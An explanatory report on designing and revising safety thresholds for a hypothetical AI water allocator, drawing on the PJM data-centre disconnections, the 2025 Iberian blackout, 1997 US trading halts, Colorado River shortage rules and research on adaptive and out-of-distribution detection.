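PJM and Savalia disagree about the cause. The chair of PJM's operating committee said after the 2026 event that data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. Savalia blames the 2024 loss on poor coordination between the utilities' reclosing and the counters, which engineers had designed separately. The 2024 timings support him, because the same number of dips spread over several minutes would not have tripped a counter set to three dips in a minute. But high voltage triggered the second wave in 2026. Coordinating the counters with the reclosing schedule would not have changed how data centres responded to high voltage,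 though it might have prevented the voltage rise by preventing the first wave.

Savalia adds that companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, so their sites also tripped together. He would stop using counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and he asks utilities to publish their reclosing schedules. He acknowledges that to ride through disturbances, some sites need new software from their suppliers or a design change that takes years, and that some existing equipment cannot do it at all.

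The new rules mostly specify how a site must behave during and after a dip. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes letting large data centres reduce their demand when the voltage is low, but requiring more than 90% of it to return within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Dominion requires sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which would have covered the events of July 2024. AEP, another utility in the region, requires them to ride through at least two voltage excursions, one fewer than the three that tripped the counters.

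Old sites matter as much as new ones, as the German retrofit showed. PJM's proposal would give existing data centres of 50 megawatts or more a year to comply, starting in January 2027 or when commercial operation begins, whichever is later. Texas exempts many sites that were already running or had approval by November 14, 2025. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC also submitted a proposal in November, following an order from the federal energy regulator, but NERC's minimum ride-through requirements are not due until 2027.

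According to Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, a NERC working group has suggested the Texas rule as the starting point for a wider standard, with local changes where studies justify them. But if every site disconnects as soon as the rule permits, a disturbance slightly worse than the rule covers will again disconnect them all at once. The rule should be a minimum, with sites staying connected longer wherever their equipment allows and disconnecting at different points beyond that minimum.

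Sites also have to come back gradually. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compared the requirements of seven North American utilities and grid operators. It found only one numerical limit on how fast demand may rise in normal operation, Southern Company's 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would take 25 minutes to return to full demand. A Texas proposal would stagger the return of disconnected sites.

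### Allocators from the same vendor

An AI allocator could recreate this problem with water. A vendor can sell many utilities the same model, with the same breaker and default threshold. Each utility might test its copy thoroughly and find nothing wrong, just as each data centre's own records would show a successful switch to backup power. This is an argument by analogy, since the evidence comes from solar panels and data centres, but the effects of simultaneous trips would add up in a similar way.

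Suppose 20 towns each have a 3,000-cubic-metre tank and the same AI, and all take water from one regional main that can deliver 32,000 cubic metres an hour. In a heatwave, the AI sends each town 1,300 cubic metres an hour while users draw 1,550. A full tank falls to the trip level of 1,000 cubic metres after eight hours. If every breaker then runs its town's pumps at their maximum of 1,800, the towns together try to draw

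$$20 \times 1800 = 36{,}000$$

cubic metres an hour, and the main cannot supply it. Each breaker has done what its utility wanted, but the towns at the far end of the main may now get less water than they did from the AI.

The towns could stagger their thresholds. If eight of them set their breakers to trip at 2,000 cubic metres, those breakers would trip after four hours. The eight towns would refill their tanks in another four hours, just as the other 12 towns' tanks fell to 1,000. If the first eight then returned to the AI's allocation, total demand on the main would be exactly 32,000 cubic metres an hour. But those eight towns could let their tanks fall by only 1,000 cubic metres, instead of 2,000, while waiting for cheap electricity.

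A gentler fallback would avoid singling out eight towns. If every town raised its inflow only to 1,600, the main could supply them all, and each tank would gain 50 cubic metres an hour. This is like having solar panels reduce their output gradually. But recovering 1,000 cubic metres would take 20 hours instead of four, and a further rise in demand could cancel the gain.

False trips could also coincide. With the cost-based threshold of 2.50 standard deviations, each town's breaker trips falsely about 55 times a year. If the towns' forecast errors were independent, 13 or more breakers would practically never trip in the same hour. If the shared model's error were the same in every town, all 20 would trip together about 55 times a year. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, 13 or more would still trip together roughly 28 times a year.

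Staggered thresholds don't help when something affects every copy equally and severely, such as a faulty update or a weather feed that goes down. For example, if 3,000 batteries of 1 megawatt each stopped discharging when they lost contact with the vendor's server, the grid would lose as much power as Europe's entire balancing reserve. During a short loss of contact, the batteries should keep following their last approved instruction. If the loss continues, they should reduce their output gradually, after delays that vary between batteries. The vendor should also install updates at a few sites at a time.

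Buying from several vendors reduces the risk only if their products fail differently. Two products with different names may use the same underlying model or weather forecast, which would make them no more independent than two breaker channels that run the same program. A utility would have to ask its vendors what their products share and how many other customers on the same grid or water main use the same settings, because it cannot discover this by testing its own system.

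## When the conditions behind a threshold no longer hold

Anyone who sets a threshold assumes that certain conditions will last. The hypothetical utility's threshold of 2.50, for example, assumes that the AI's demand forecasts are right on average in safe hours and about 150 cubic metres too low in dangerous ones. If that stops being true, the breaker can pass every proof test and still trip at the wrong times. This can happen in four ways:

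1. The danger appears in a quantity that the breaker doesn't measure.
2. The scale changes, so the same number represents a smaller or larger event than before.
3. The environment changes, and events that used to be rare become common.
4. The allocator itself changes the data that engineers used to set the threshold.

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows an unmeasured danger, a 1997 US trading halt shows a change of scale, and the Colorado River's shortage rules show a change in the environment. None of these cases involved machine learning.

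### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. Automatic load shedding disconnected users as the frequency fell, as designed, but it couldn't stop the collapse. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

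A grid's voltage can be dangerous while its frequency is normal, because voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current but may produce it when it carries little (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Reducing the load on the lines therefore tends to raise the voltage.

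In the half hour before the collapse, the operators had been dealing with a different problem. Between 12:03 and 12:22 p.m., the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which voltage, frequency and power flows swung back and forth. The operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten transmission lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These steps all raised the voltage. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was still within its limits.

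| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
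| 12:33:19 | The two countries' grids begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Under Spanish rules, these wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became less loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which tripped more plants. Germany's 50.2 hertz rule could have tripped thousands of installations at once, whereas in Spain each trip made the next more likely.

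A better defence against low frequency would have made little difference. The frequency fell only after the grid had lost a great deal of generation. Bialek notes that load shedding then made the overvoltage worse, because the disconnected users had been absorbing reactive power and the lines now carried even less current. But investigators found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that they also simulated a grid with more spinning machinery, and it still fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

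Spain's rules left little or no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which power plants could disconnect. Most of Europe runs its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but a Spanish grid code from 1998 allowed up to 435. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so the margin was either zero or 5 kilovolts, about 1%. With the usual European limit of 420, it would have been 15 or 20 kilovolts.

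Some plants disconnected even earlier than the rules allowed. Their owners had set the protection to trip below the required voltage, or to trip instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Some relays measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the rules. Bialek says the transmission voltage stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, by which time plants supplying about 2 gigawatts had already tripped. Modern Power Systems, writing about the investigators' earlier factual report, says the voltage passed 435 kilovolts during this sequence of trips, so the exact moment is uncertain. The cause of many trips is also uncertain, because some owners told investigators they had no fault recordings, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'*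 (2026).

An automatic response to high voltage was technically possible. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch the rest on by hand, which took too long. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. The investigators' simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They recommended automatic control of reactors and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

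The hypothetical utility's tank-level breaker would also fail to trip if one of its wells became contaminated, because the tank would stay full. If the level fell for another reason, the fallback would run all the pumps and bring in contaminated water faster.

### Trading halts set in index points

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988 and set the thresholds in points of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. A fall of 250 points in a day stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 stopped it for two. In late 1988 the Dow stood at about 2,148, so a 250-point fall was more than 11%. By March 1996 it had risen to 5,585, and the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported complaints that the thresholds were obsolete.

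| Date | Dow | First threshold | Fall required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1988 | 2,148 | 250 points | 11.6% |
| March 1996 | 5,585 | 250 points | 4.5% |
| October 27, 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points | 4.5% |

Later in 1996, the US securities regulator urged the exchanges to halt trading only for declines of "historic proportions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. By October 1997, the exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had risen too.

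The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* describes the first time the halts took effect. On October 27, the Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. It resumed at 3:06, and the Dow reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30, which ended the session 30 minutes early. The Dow had lost 7.18%, its tenth-largest percentage fall since 1915, but the designers had meant the halts for much larger falls. The first threshold would have had to be about 900 points to represent the same percentage as in 1988, and at that level the market would have stayed open.

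Growth in the index also narrowed the gap between the two thresholds in percentage terms. In 1988 the gap was 150 index points, or 7 percentage points. In 1997 it was 200 index points but only 2.6 percentage points, not much wider than in China's short-lived breaker of 2016. The magnet effect may therefore have hastened the second halt, although the timing alone can't show that it did.

The exchanges then considered thresholds of 10% and 20%, converted into points at the end of each year. The SEC noted in 1998 testimony that only two market events since 1915 would have reached them. Percentage thresholds adjust for growth in the index, but they can still be wrong if the market becomes more volatile.

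The utility's threshold is also a fixed number of cubic metres. Suppose the town grows by 40%, and the AI's forecast errors and the tank's usual drain rate grow in proportion. An excess of 125 cubic metres over the forecast is then only 1.8 standard deviations, and false trips rise from 55 a year to about 320. The breaker on tank level, however, trips too late. Its trip level of 1,000 cubic metres assumes that the tank loses 250 an hour during the two hours before the fallback takes effect. At 350 an hour, the tank falls to 300, which is less than the 400 the hospital needs.

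### The Colorado River's shortage rules

In 2007 the US government adopted rules for cutting deliveries from the Colorado River, which now supplies about 40 million people. The indicator was the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam. Each August, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, projected the lake's level for the following January. If the projection was 1,075 feet or lower, Arizona and Nevada would receive less water that year. The cuts began at 333,000 acre-feet and rose to 417,000 below 1,050 feet and 500,000 below 1,025. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, roughly what three households use in a year.)

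Planners had tested the rules mainly against the river's flows over the previous century, but the years since 2000 have been much drier. The cuts were also small compared with the shortfall. The Bureau estimated that even in an ordinary year, about 1.2 million acre-feet more left Lake Mead than entered it, through deliveries and evaporation. The largest cut would have left

$$1{,}200{,}000 - 500{,}000 = 700{,}000$$

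acre-feet of that gap, so the lake would have kept falling after the last threshold. The threshold and the size of the response both depended on how much water the planners expected.

The states supplemented the rules in 2019 with a drought plan that started at 1,090 feet instead of 1,075. At the lowest levels, it raised the combined reductions for Arizona, Nevada and California to 1.1 million acre-feet. The government declared the first shortage in August 2021. It also paid farms and cities to use less water. KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026) reports that the Biden administration set aside billions of dollars for work on the river.

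Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, fell to record lows in 2026 after a winter with very little snow. On August 21, the Interior Department (2026) issued replacement rules that cover only 2027 and 2028, along with a ten-year framework for writing later ones. *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* (Duhownik) puts the total reduction for Arizona, California and Nevada at 3.5 million acre-feet over the two years, an average of 1.75 million a year. This average is three and a half times the largest cut in the 2007 rules. Nevada's cut rises from at most 20,000 acre-feet a year under those rules to 210,000.

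The old agreements expired on October 1, 2026, and the government began changing the releases from Lake Powell to Lake Mead that day. Wyoming Public Media's *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1* (2026) explains that deliveries from Lake Mead don't change until January 1, 2027. Arizona, California and Nevada have until then to sign an agreement on how to share the cuts, and they had not done so by October 1. Nevada had already sued the government over the plan in August, and Arizona joined the lawsuit in October. In late November, KJZZ reported that federal spending on five conservation programmes in the river basin had fallen from $675 million in the 18 months before the Trump administration to $200 million in its first 18 months. These programmes were one of the measures that supplemented the old thresholds, and their funding is shrinking as the cuts grow.

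The level of Lake Mead has also become harder to interpret. SciTechDaily's *Lake Powell Just Hit Its Lowest Level Ever* describes how officials held back water in Lake Powell in 2026 to keep it generating electricity. This lowered Lake Mead without making the river any drier. A threshold on the combined contents of both reservoirs would have avoided this problem, but it could have missed the danger to power generation at one of them.

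### The argument over stationarity

Planners who use a century of flow records to set a threshold assume *stationarity*, meaning that a river's flow varies from year to year but its average and range of variation stay the same. In 2008 the hydrologist Christopher Milly and six colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flows too much for water planners to keep assuming stationarity by default.

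Other hydrologists disagreed about the remedy. Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby argued in 2015 that a model with a changing average requires estimating more quantities, usually from the same short record, so it can be less reliable than the simple model it replaces. A planner also has to know how the change will continue. Extending a 20-year decline for another 50 years can produce a worse forecast than assuming no trend.

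Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret a long drought. Suppose a river has a long-run average of 15 million acre-feet a year, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 million, and then averages only 12.5 million for 20 years. The standard error of an average over $n$ years is

$$\sigma\, n^{H-1}$$

where $H$ describes how strongly wet and dry years cluster. If each year is independent, $H$ is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.89 million. An average that low would then occur in about one 20-year period in 400, which is strong evidence that the river has changed. If $H$ is 0.7, the standard error is 1.6 million, and the same drought would occur in about one period in 16. It could easily be a long natural swing. A century of data contains only five separate 20-year periods, so it often can't settle which value of $H$ is right.

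Planners building a dam to last a hundred years need to know whether a dry period is a natural swing, which will eventually end, or a lasting change. The distinction matters less for a threshold that applies for two years. In either case, the next two years are likely to resemble the recent dry ones more than the average of the past century, and the old record makes the future look more certain than it is. The case for rules that apply for shorter periods therefore doesn't depend on who is right about stationarity.

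### When the allocator changes its own data

At the utility, the AI itself could make a threshold wrong, even if the town and the weather stayed the same. Suppose engineers based the threshold on a drain rate of 250 cubic metres an hour, taken from accurate records of the years when the old timetable controlled the pumps. The AI turns the pumps off when electricity is expensive, so the tank may now regularly lose 500 cubic metres an hour, too fast for the fallback to stop it running too low after the breaker trips.

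People can also adapt to the AI. If it fills the tank before dawn and farmers notice that the pressure is best at 5 a.m., they may all start irrigating then. Demand becomes more concentrated, and the forecast errors grow. Engineers then retrain the AI on the new pattern, it changes the pumping schedule, and the farmers adapt again. The economist Robert Lucas similarly warned in 1976 that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another.

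No published case appears to show an AI allocator for water or power undermining its own breaker in this way. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such allocators exist and a utility would find it hard to distinguish this cause from a change in the weather. The closest documented example involves the human operators in Spain. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) notes that steps to damp oscillations can also reduce the margin against overvoltage. The operators reduced the oscillations they were watching, but this moved the grid closer to its overvoltage thresholds.

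The utility could recalculate its thresholds after each retraining, using only the records from the new version. But with monthly retraining, those records would contain less than one dangerous hour on average, so they would provide even less evidence about missed trips than a three-month log-only trial.

### How a shift affects the utility's threshold

Suppose the average reading in safe hours rises from 0 to 1 standard deviation, because the AI now underestimates ordinary demand by 50 cubic metres an hour. The probability that a safe hour exceeds the threshold of 2.50 rises from 0.62% to about 6.7%, or

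$$1 - \Phi(2.50 - 1) \approx 0.067$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That causes about 590 false trips a year instead of 55.

Now suppose that safe hours stay the same but the average in dangerous hours falls from 3 to 2. This could happen if a drought reduced the output of the utility's wells, so that a smaller excess of demand became dangerous. The probability of missing a dangerous hour is then

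$$\Phi(2.50 - 2) \approx 0.69$$

or 69%, compared with 31% before. The table gives yearly losses, again counting a missed dangerous hour as 50 false trips.

| Condition | Threshold | False trips a year | Dangerous hours missed | Yearly losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.50 | 55 | 31% | 190 |
| Safe average rises by 1 | 2.50 | 590 | 31% | 720 |
| Safe average rises by 1, threshold recalculated | 3.50 | 55 | 69% | 360 |
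| Dangerous average falls by 1 | 2.50 | 55 | 69% | 360 |

After the safe average rises, the old threshold is worse than having no breaker, in which case losses would be 438 a year. Recalculating the threshold halves the losses but doesn't restore the original performance, because safe and dangerous hours have become more alike. When the dangerous average falls, recalculating doesn't help, because the best threshold is still almost exactly 2.50. The utility would need a different indicator to do better.

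Staff would notice within days if false trips rose from one a week to 11. A fall in the dangerous average would take much longer to notice, because it only reduces the breaker's trips from about 61 a year to 57. That count varies randomly by about eight trips from year to year, so the utility could lose most of its protection without any visible change in the breaker's log.

### Known dangers and unlisted ones

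All of these figures concern a danger that the utility has already thought of. For a heatwave, it can estimate how often the danger occurs, what the readings look like and how much harm a missed trip does. A contaminated well doesn't appear in the calculation, which in effect treats its probability as zero. The 31% miss rate is therefore the share of dangerous *heatwave* hours that the breaker misses. If a fraction $u$ of all dangerous hours come from causes that don't affect the indicator, the true miss rate is

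$$u + (1-u) \times 0.31$$

If $u$ is one third, that is 54%. The utility can't estimate $u$ from its breaker's records, because the breaker doesn't respond to those causes.

Experts may already know about a danger that is missing from the list. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the collapse a first-of-its-kind event. The speed and scale of the cascade were new, but engineers already knew about most of the weaknesses behind it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that generators and users had often disconnected as a result. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and they had an interest in describing the problem as one of grid management because Spain's regulator was investigating both the grid operator and large generating companies in 2026. However,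 the official investigators also saw strong similarities to a grid failure in southeast Europe in 2024, according to Power Magazine.

The remedy for dangers like these is to investigate small incidents. The investigators recommended routine checks whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly in normal operation, which could have revealed the faulty settings before they mattered. The utility could likewise investigate whenever a user reports low pressure while the tank is full.

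Nobody can make a complete list, though. Bialek warns that engineers don't yet understand how thousands of inverters behave together on one grid. In northern Scotland in 2021, voltage oscillations came and went for no apparent reason. Measuring consequences, such as the pressure at the hospital, can catch some problems whose causes are unknown, but the warning may come late, so the utility also needs a margin that no calculation can fully justify. The European voltage limit of 420 kilovolts would have provided such a margin in Spain, even if nobody had foreseen this cascade.

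### The case for fixed limits

Despite these failures, a fixed threshold has advantages over one that changes continually. An operator can remember it more easily during an emergency, and a farmer who can see the tank's level can check whether the utility followed its own rule.

A fixed limit is also easier to test. If the trip level is always 1,000 cubic metres, engineers can run thousands of simulated faults against it, and the results stay valid until somebody changes the equipment or the allocator. If the level moves every day, they also have to test the rule that moves it. A fixed limit also can't drift with a gradual fault in the data, as a baseline recalculated every month can.

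A threshold set in advance is also hard to bargain away, and people find it much easier to agree on a limit before they know who will need an exception. The states accepted the rule for cutting Colorado River deliveries in 2007, before anyone knew when it would apply. When the projection for Lake Mead fell below 1,075 feet in 2021, the cuts were too small, but they took effect on time. Negotiations over the rule's replacement missed several deadlines and ended in deadlock, as Duhownik reports. By the time the old agreements expired, the states' river commissioners had not negotiated for months, according to FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026).

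A bad limit is as hard to remove as a good one. Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts had been in its grid code for 27 years when the grid collapsed. The thresholds for the stock market trading halts introduced in 1988 stayed in points for almost a decade, although anyone could calculate that they were shrinking as a percentage of the index. A fixed limit can also falsely reassure staff who know it exists but have forgotten the assumptions behind it.

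The case for keeping a limit fixed is strongest when the limit is based on a physical requirement that rarely changes. The hospital's need for 400 cubic metres in the tank doesn't depend on the weather or the version of the AI, so the utility has little reason to revise it. The threshold of 2.50 depends on forecast errors, the frequency of heatwaves and the cost of a missed trip, any of which could change within a year. The trip level of 1,000 cubic metres is only partly fixed, because 400 of it is the hospital's need and another 500 is based on an estimate of how fast the tank drains. The utility could record the assumed drain rate of 250 cubic metres an hour next to the trip level, so that an operator who sees the tank losing 350 an hour knows the limit no longer protects the hospital.

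## Thresholds that adapt, and their own weaknesses

The utility could let the threshold follow conditions rather than rely on an operator to notice that the tank is draining faster than expected when the trip level was set. Software could recompute the threshold every day from recent readings, or adjust it after each trip. The utility could also replace the threshold with a test for unfamiliar data or a simulation of the next few hours, or set dates on which people must revise it. Each method removes some weakness of a fixed number, as a volatility trigger does for a stock exchange, but also fails in ways that a fixed number can't. Most of the evidence comes from finance, robotics and image recognition, with little from water and power.

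### Recomputing the threshold from recent data

A simple rolling threshold trips the breaker when a reading exceeds the average of the past 30 days by three standard deviations. If a town's growth made forecast errors larger, the threshold would rise with them, and the number of false trips would hardly change.

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm, not a breaker, at the French electricity producer EDF that also compares new data with the past. It checks every day-ahead production forecast, a list of 48 half-hourly values, against three years of history. Experts can't read all the forecasts, so the system ranks them and e-mails only the most unusual ones. This short list is a weakness if a fault distorts hundreds of forecasts at once, because only a few of them would be sent.

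A rolling threshold works badly when the indicator changes slowly. Suppose the indicator rises by the same step $\delta$ every day. The past 30 readings are then 1 to 30 steps below today's, so today's reading stands 15.5 steps above their average. Their standard deviation is

$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{30^2-1}{12}} \approx 8.66\,\delta$$

and three of those come to about 26 steps. The threshold is therefore always about 10 steps ahead of the indicator, and the breaker never trips, however high the indicator climbs. A larger $\delta$ doesn't help, because it raises the threshold in the same proportion.

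A longer window doesn't help either. As the window grows, the gap between the reading and the average approaches $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) standard deviations, so any rule that requires three will miss the drift. Lowering the requirement to 1.7 would catch it, but with daily readings it would also cause a false trip more than once a month.

The gauge error at Lake Lanier grew by about 0.44 inches a day. Suppose the Corps had compared the gauge with a hand reading every day and applied the rolling rule to the difference. Once the drift had lasted a month, the difference would have stood 6.8 inches above its average, and the threshold 11.4 inches above it. A fixed limit of two inches would have tripped on the fifth day. (The rolling rule can trip in the first days of a drift, while the window still holds mostly steady readings, but only if each daily step is larger than about 0.7 of the indicator's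 usual standard deviation.)

A cumulative sum avoids this problem if its reference value stays fixed. If the indicator rises by a tenth of its original standard deviation each day, a cumulative sum with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ trips on day 15, ignoring random noise. It would also trip if the town were simply growing, so somebody would have to look beyond the indicator to find the cause.

A long emergency can also raise an adaptive threshold. If a heatwave held the utility's readings at an average of 3 for a month, a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations above the rolling average would rise to 5.5. The breaker would then miss over 99% of dangerous hours, compared with 31% for the fixed threshold. Anyone who could falsify the readings slightly each day could raise the threshold in the same way.

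### Adjusting the threshold after every reading

*Conformal* methods use past forecast errors to set a range that should contain the next value with a chosen frequency, such as 99% of the time. The ordinary versions assume that the order of the readings carries no information, which is false if conditions are changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced this assumption with feedback:

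$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of readings that should fall outside the range, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest reading fell outside it and 0 otherwise. For the utility's breaker, the threshold would be the level that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors stayed below. A reading above the threshold lowers $\alpha_t$, which raises the threshold. The step size $\gamma$ controls how much $\alpha_t$ changes after each reading.

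Suppose $\alpha$ and the initial $\alpha_t$ are both 1%, and $\gamma$ is 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used. One reading above the threshold lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00495 and moves the threshold from the 99th percentile of past errors to about the 99.5th. Each reading below it raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00005, so undoing the effect of one high reading takes 99 hours without another.

The method can be used with any forecasting model, including a neural network, and it comes with an unusually strong guarantee. For any sequence of data, after $T$ readings,

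$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the utility's numbers, the right-hand side is $199/T$. The target is 88 high readings a year, and the actual number can be off by at most 199. Over ten years, the rate of high readings has to be between 0.77% and 1.23%.

But this guarantee covers how often readings exceed the threshold, not whether they are dangerous. The breaker would still trip about 1% of the time in a decade without an emergency. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular day. *conformalForecast* (2026), which documents a software package for these methods, notes that long-run calibration doesn't imply coverage in every shorter period. The year's average would still be on target if all 88 high readings fell in one heatwave of less than four days, with the range wrong every hour.

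If the method alone set the trip threshold, it could disable the breaker during a heatwave. If three hourly readings in a row exceed the rising threshold, $\alpha_t$ falls from 0.01 to −0.00485. The method then makes the threshold infinite for about 97 hours, until $\alpha_t$ climbs back to zero. The feedback has worked correctly, since three high readings in three hours are far too many for a target of 1%. Preventing $\alpha_t$ from going below zero would keep the breaker working, but the guarantee as proved would no longer apply. A step size ten times smaller would avoid the problem for much longer, but it would also make the threshold slow to adapt and the bound ten times looser.

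Adaptive thresholds also have a drawback when conditions are stable. Even a perfectly placed threshold would not produce exactly 88 high readings every year, because chance alone causes variations of about nine. Holding the count closer to 88 than that requires moving a threshold that was already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can keep the long-run average within roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its target without making its errors accumulate faster on stable data. Any tighter requirement makes them accumulate faster. The fixed-step update is tighter, so its coverage keeps fluctuating from moment to moment even if nothing changes.

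Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share prices, predicting volatility with a target of 90% coverage. The non-adaptive version failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive one stayed close to 90%. They showed results for four shares on which the non-adaptive version clearly failed, and reported that the adaptive one did well on all 12 they examined. However, they measured coverage over two years of trading at a time, so a week of very poor coverage might not show up in their results.

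*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives short-term bounds that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance, although the errors must be distributed smoothly enough. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) combines conformal methods with pretrained forecasting models, which could suit a utility with few records.

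*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead limits the probability of even one false alarm in a whole period of operation. Its monitor checks whether a barrier certificate, the kind of safety function used in the microgrid test, still describes the real system. The limit on false alarms holds whenever the monitoring stops, so engineers can check continuously without the risk building up, but it does not cover missed alarms.

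### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because an AI is least reliable in conditions missing from its training data, a breaker could watch for unfamiliar inputs instead of high ones. One way is to measure the distance from the training data, using the same kind of formula as Hotelling's $T^2$ for pressure sensors. For two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each measured in standard deviations from its average and with a correlation of $\rho$, the squared distance is

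$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose temperature and demand have a correlation of 0.8. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average scores 4.4. An equally hot day with demand two standard deviations below average scores 40. The second day is much more unusual and might mean that a meter has failed, but the first is more likely to empty the tank.

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses such a distance to decide when to switch off a learned controller, which sets 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. A neural network compresses each measurement of the beam from 16,000 numbers to three. If these three numbers are too far from the training data, a slower controller that needs no model takes over. When a magnet moved from its usual position, the distance rose from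 roughly 2–4 to 5–6. This supports using the distance as an indicator, but it doesn't test whether switching keeps the beam safe. Saxena and Scheinker describe the threshold as something to calibrate for each system, so the utility would still have to choose the threshold itself.

Another method trains several models on the same records and measures how much they disagree. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports a test on 271 artificially distorted or blurred brain scans. Disagreement among three copies of a model rose by 23–31% when the scans were most severely altered, while a single model's confidence barely changed.

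But the models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that suddenly travelled at 1.5 times its training speed on a slippery patch. The models' disagreement did not change noticeably and stayed below the alarm level until the car crashed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Depending on the training method, the models' disagreement may reflect random starting values and training settings rather than missing knowledge. Five demand models trained on the same mild summers could all give the same wrong forecast for a heatwave.

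More data of the same kind can make disagreement between models less useful, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. With enough familiar data, the models settle on the same answers, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues also tested detectors that rely on an image classifier's confidence. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs, for example, may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to a demand model, which isn't a classifier, but the objection that confidence doesn't show whether an input is familiar still applies.

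The utility's cost rule has the same problem. It requires $f_1$, the likelihood of a reading in dangerous hours, which nobody knows for unfamiliar conditions. A detector based only on $f_0$, the likelihood in safe hours, treats readings of −4 and 4 the same because they are equally rare in safe hours. But a reading of −4 means that demand was 200 cubic metres below the forecast, which doesn't threaten the hospital.

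Results for learned controllers, as opposed to classifiers, are mixed. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only two statistics, an average over each run and a measure of similarity to the training data. On standard tests, it was about five percentage points more accurate than strong competitors and needed about 1/600 of the computing. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing. Several reliably found corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to its controls remained difficult to detect. The utility's equivalents would be an hour-old tank reading that looks current and a worn pump that delivers less than the AI ordered, both ordinary faults.

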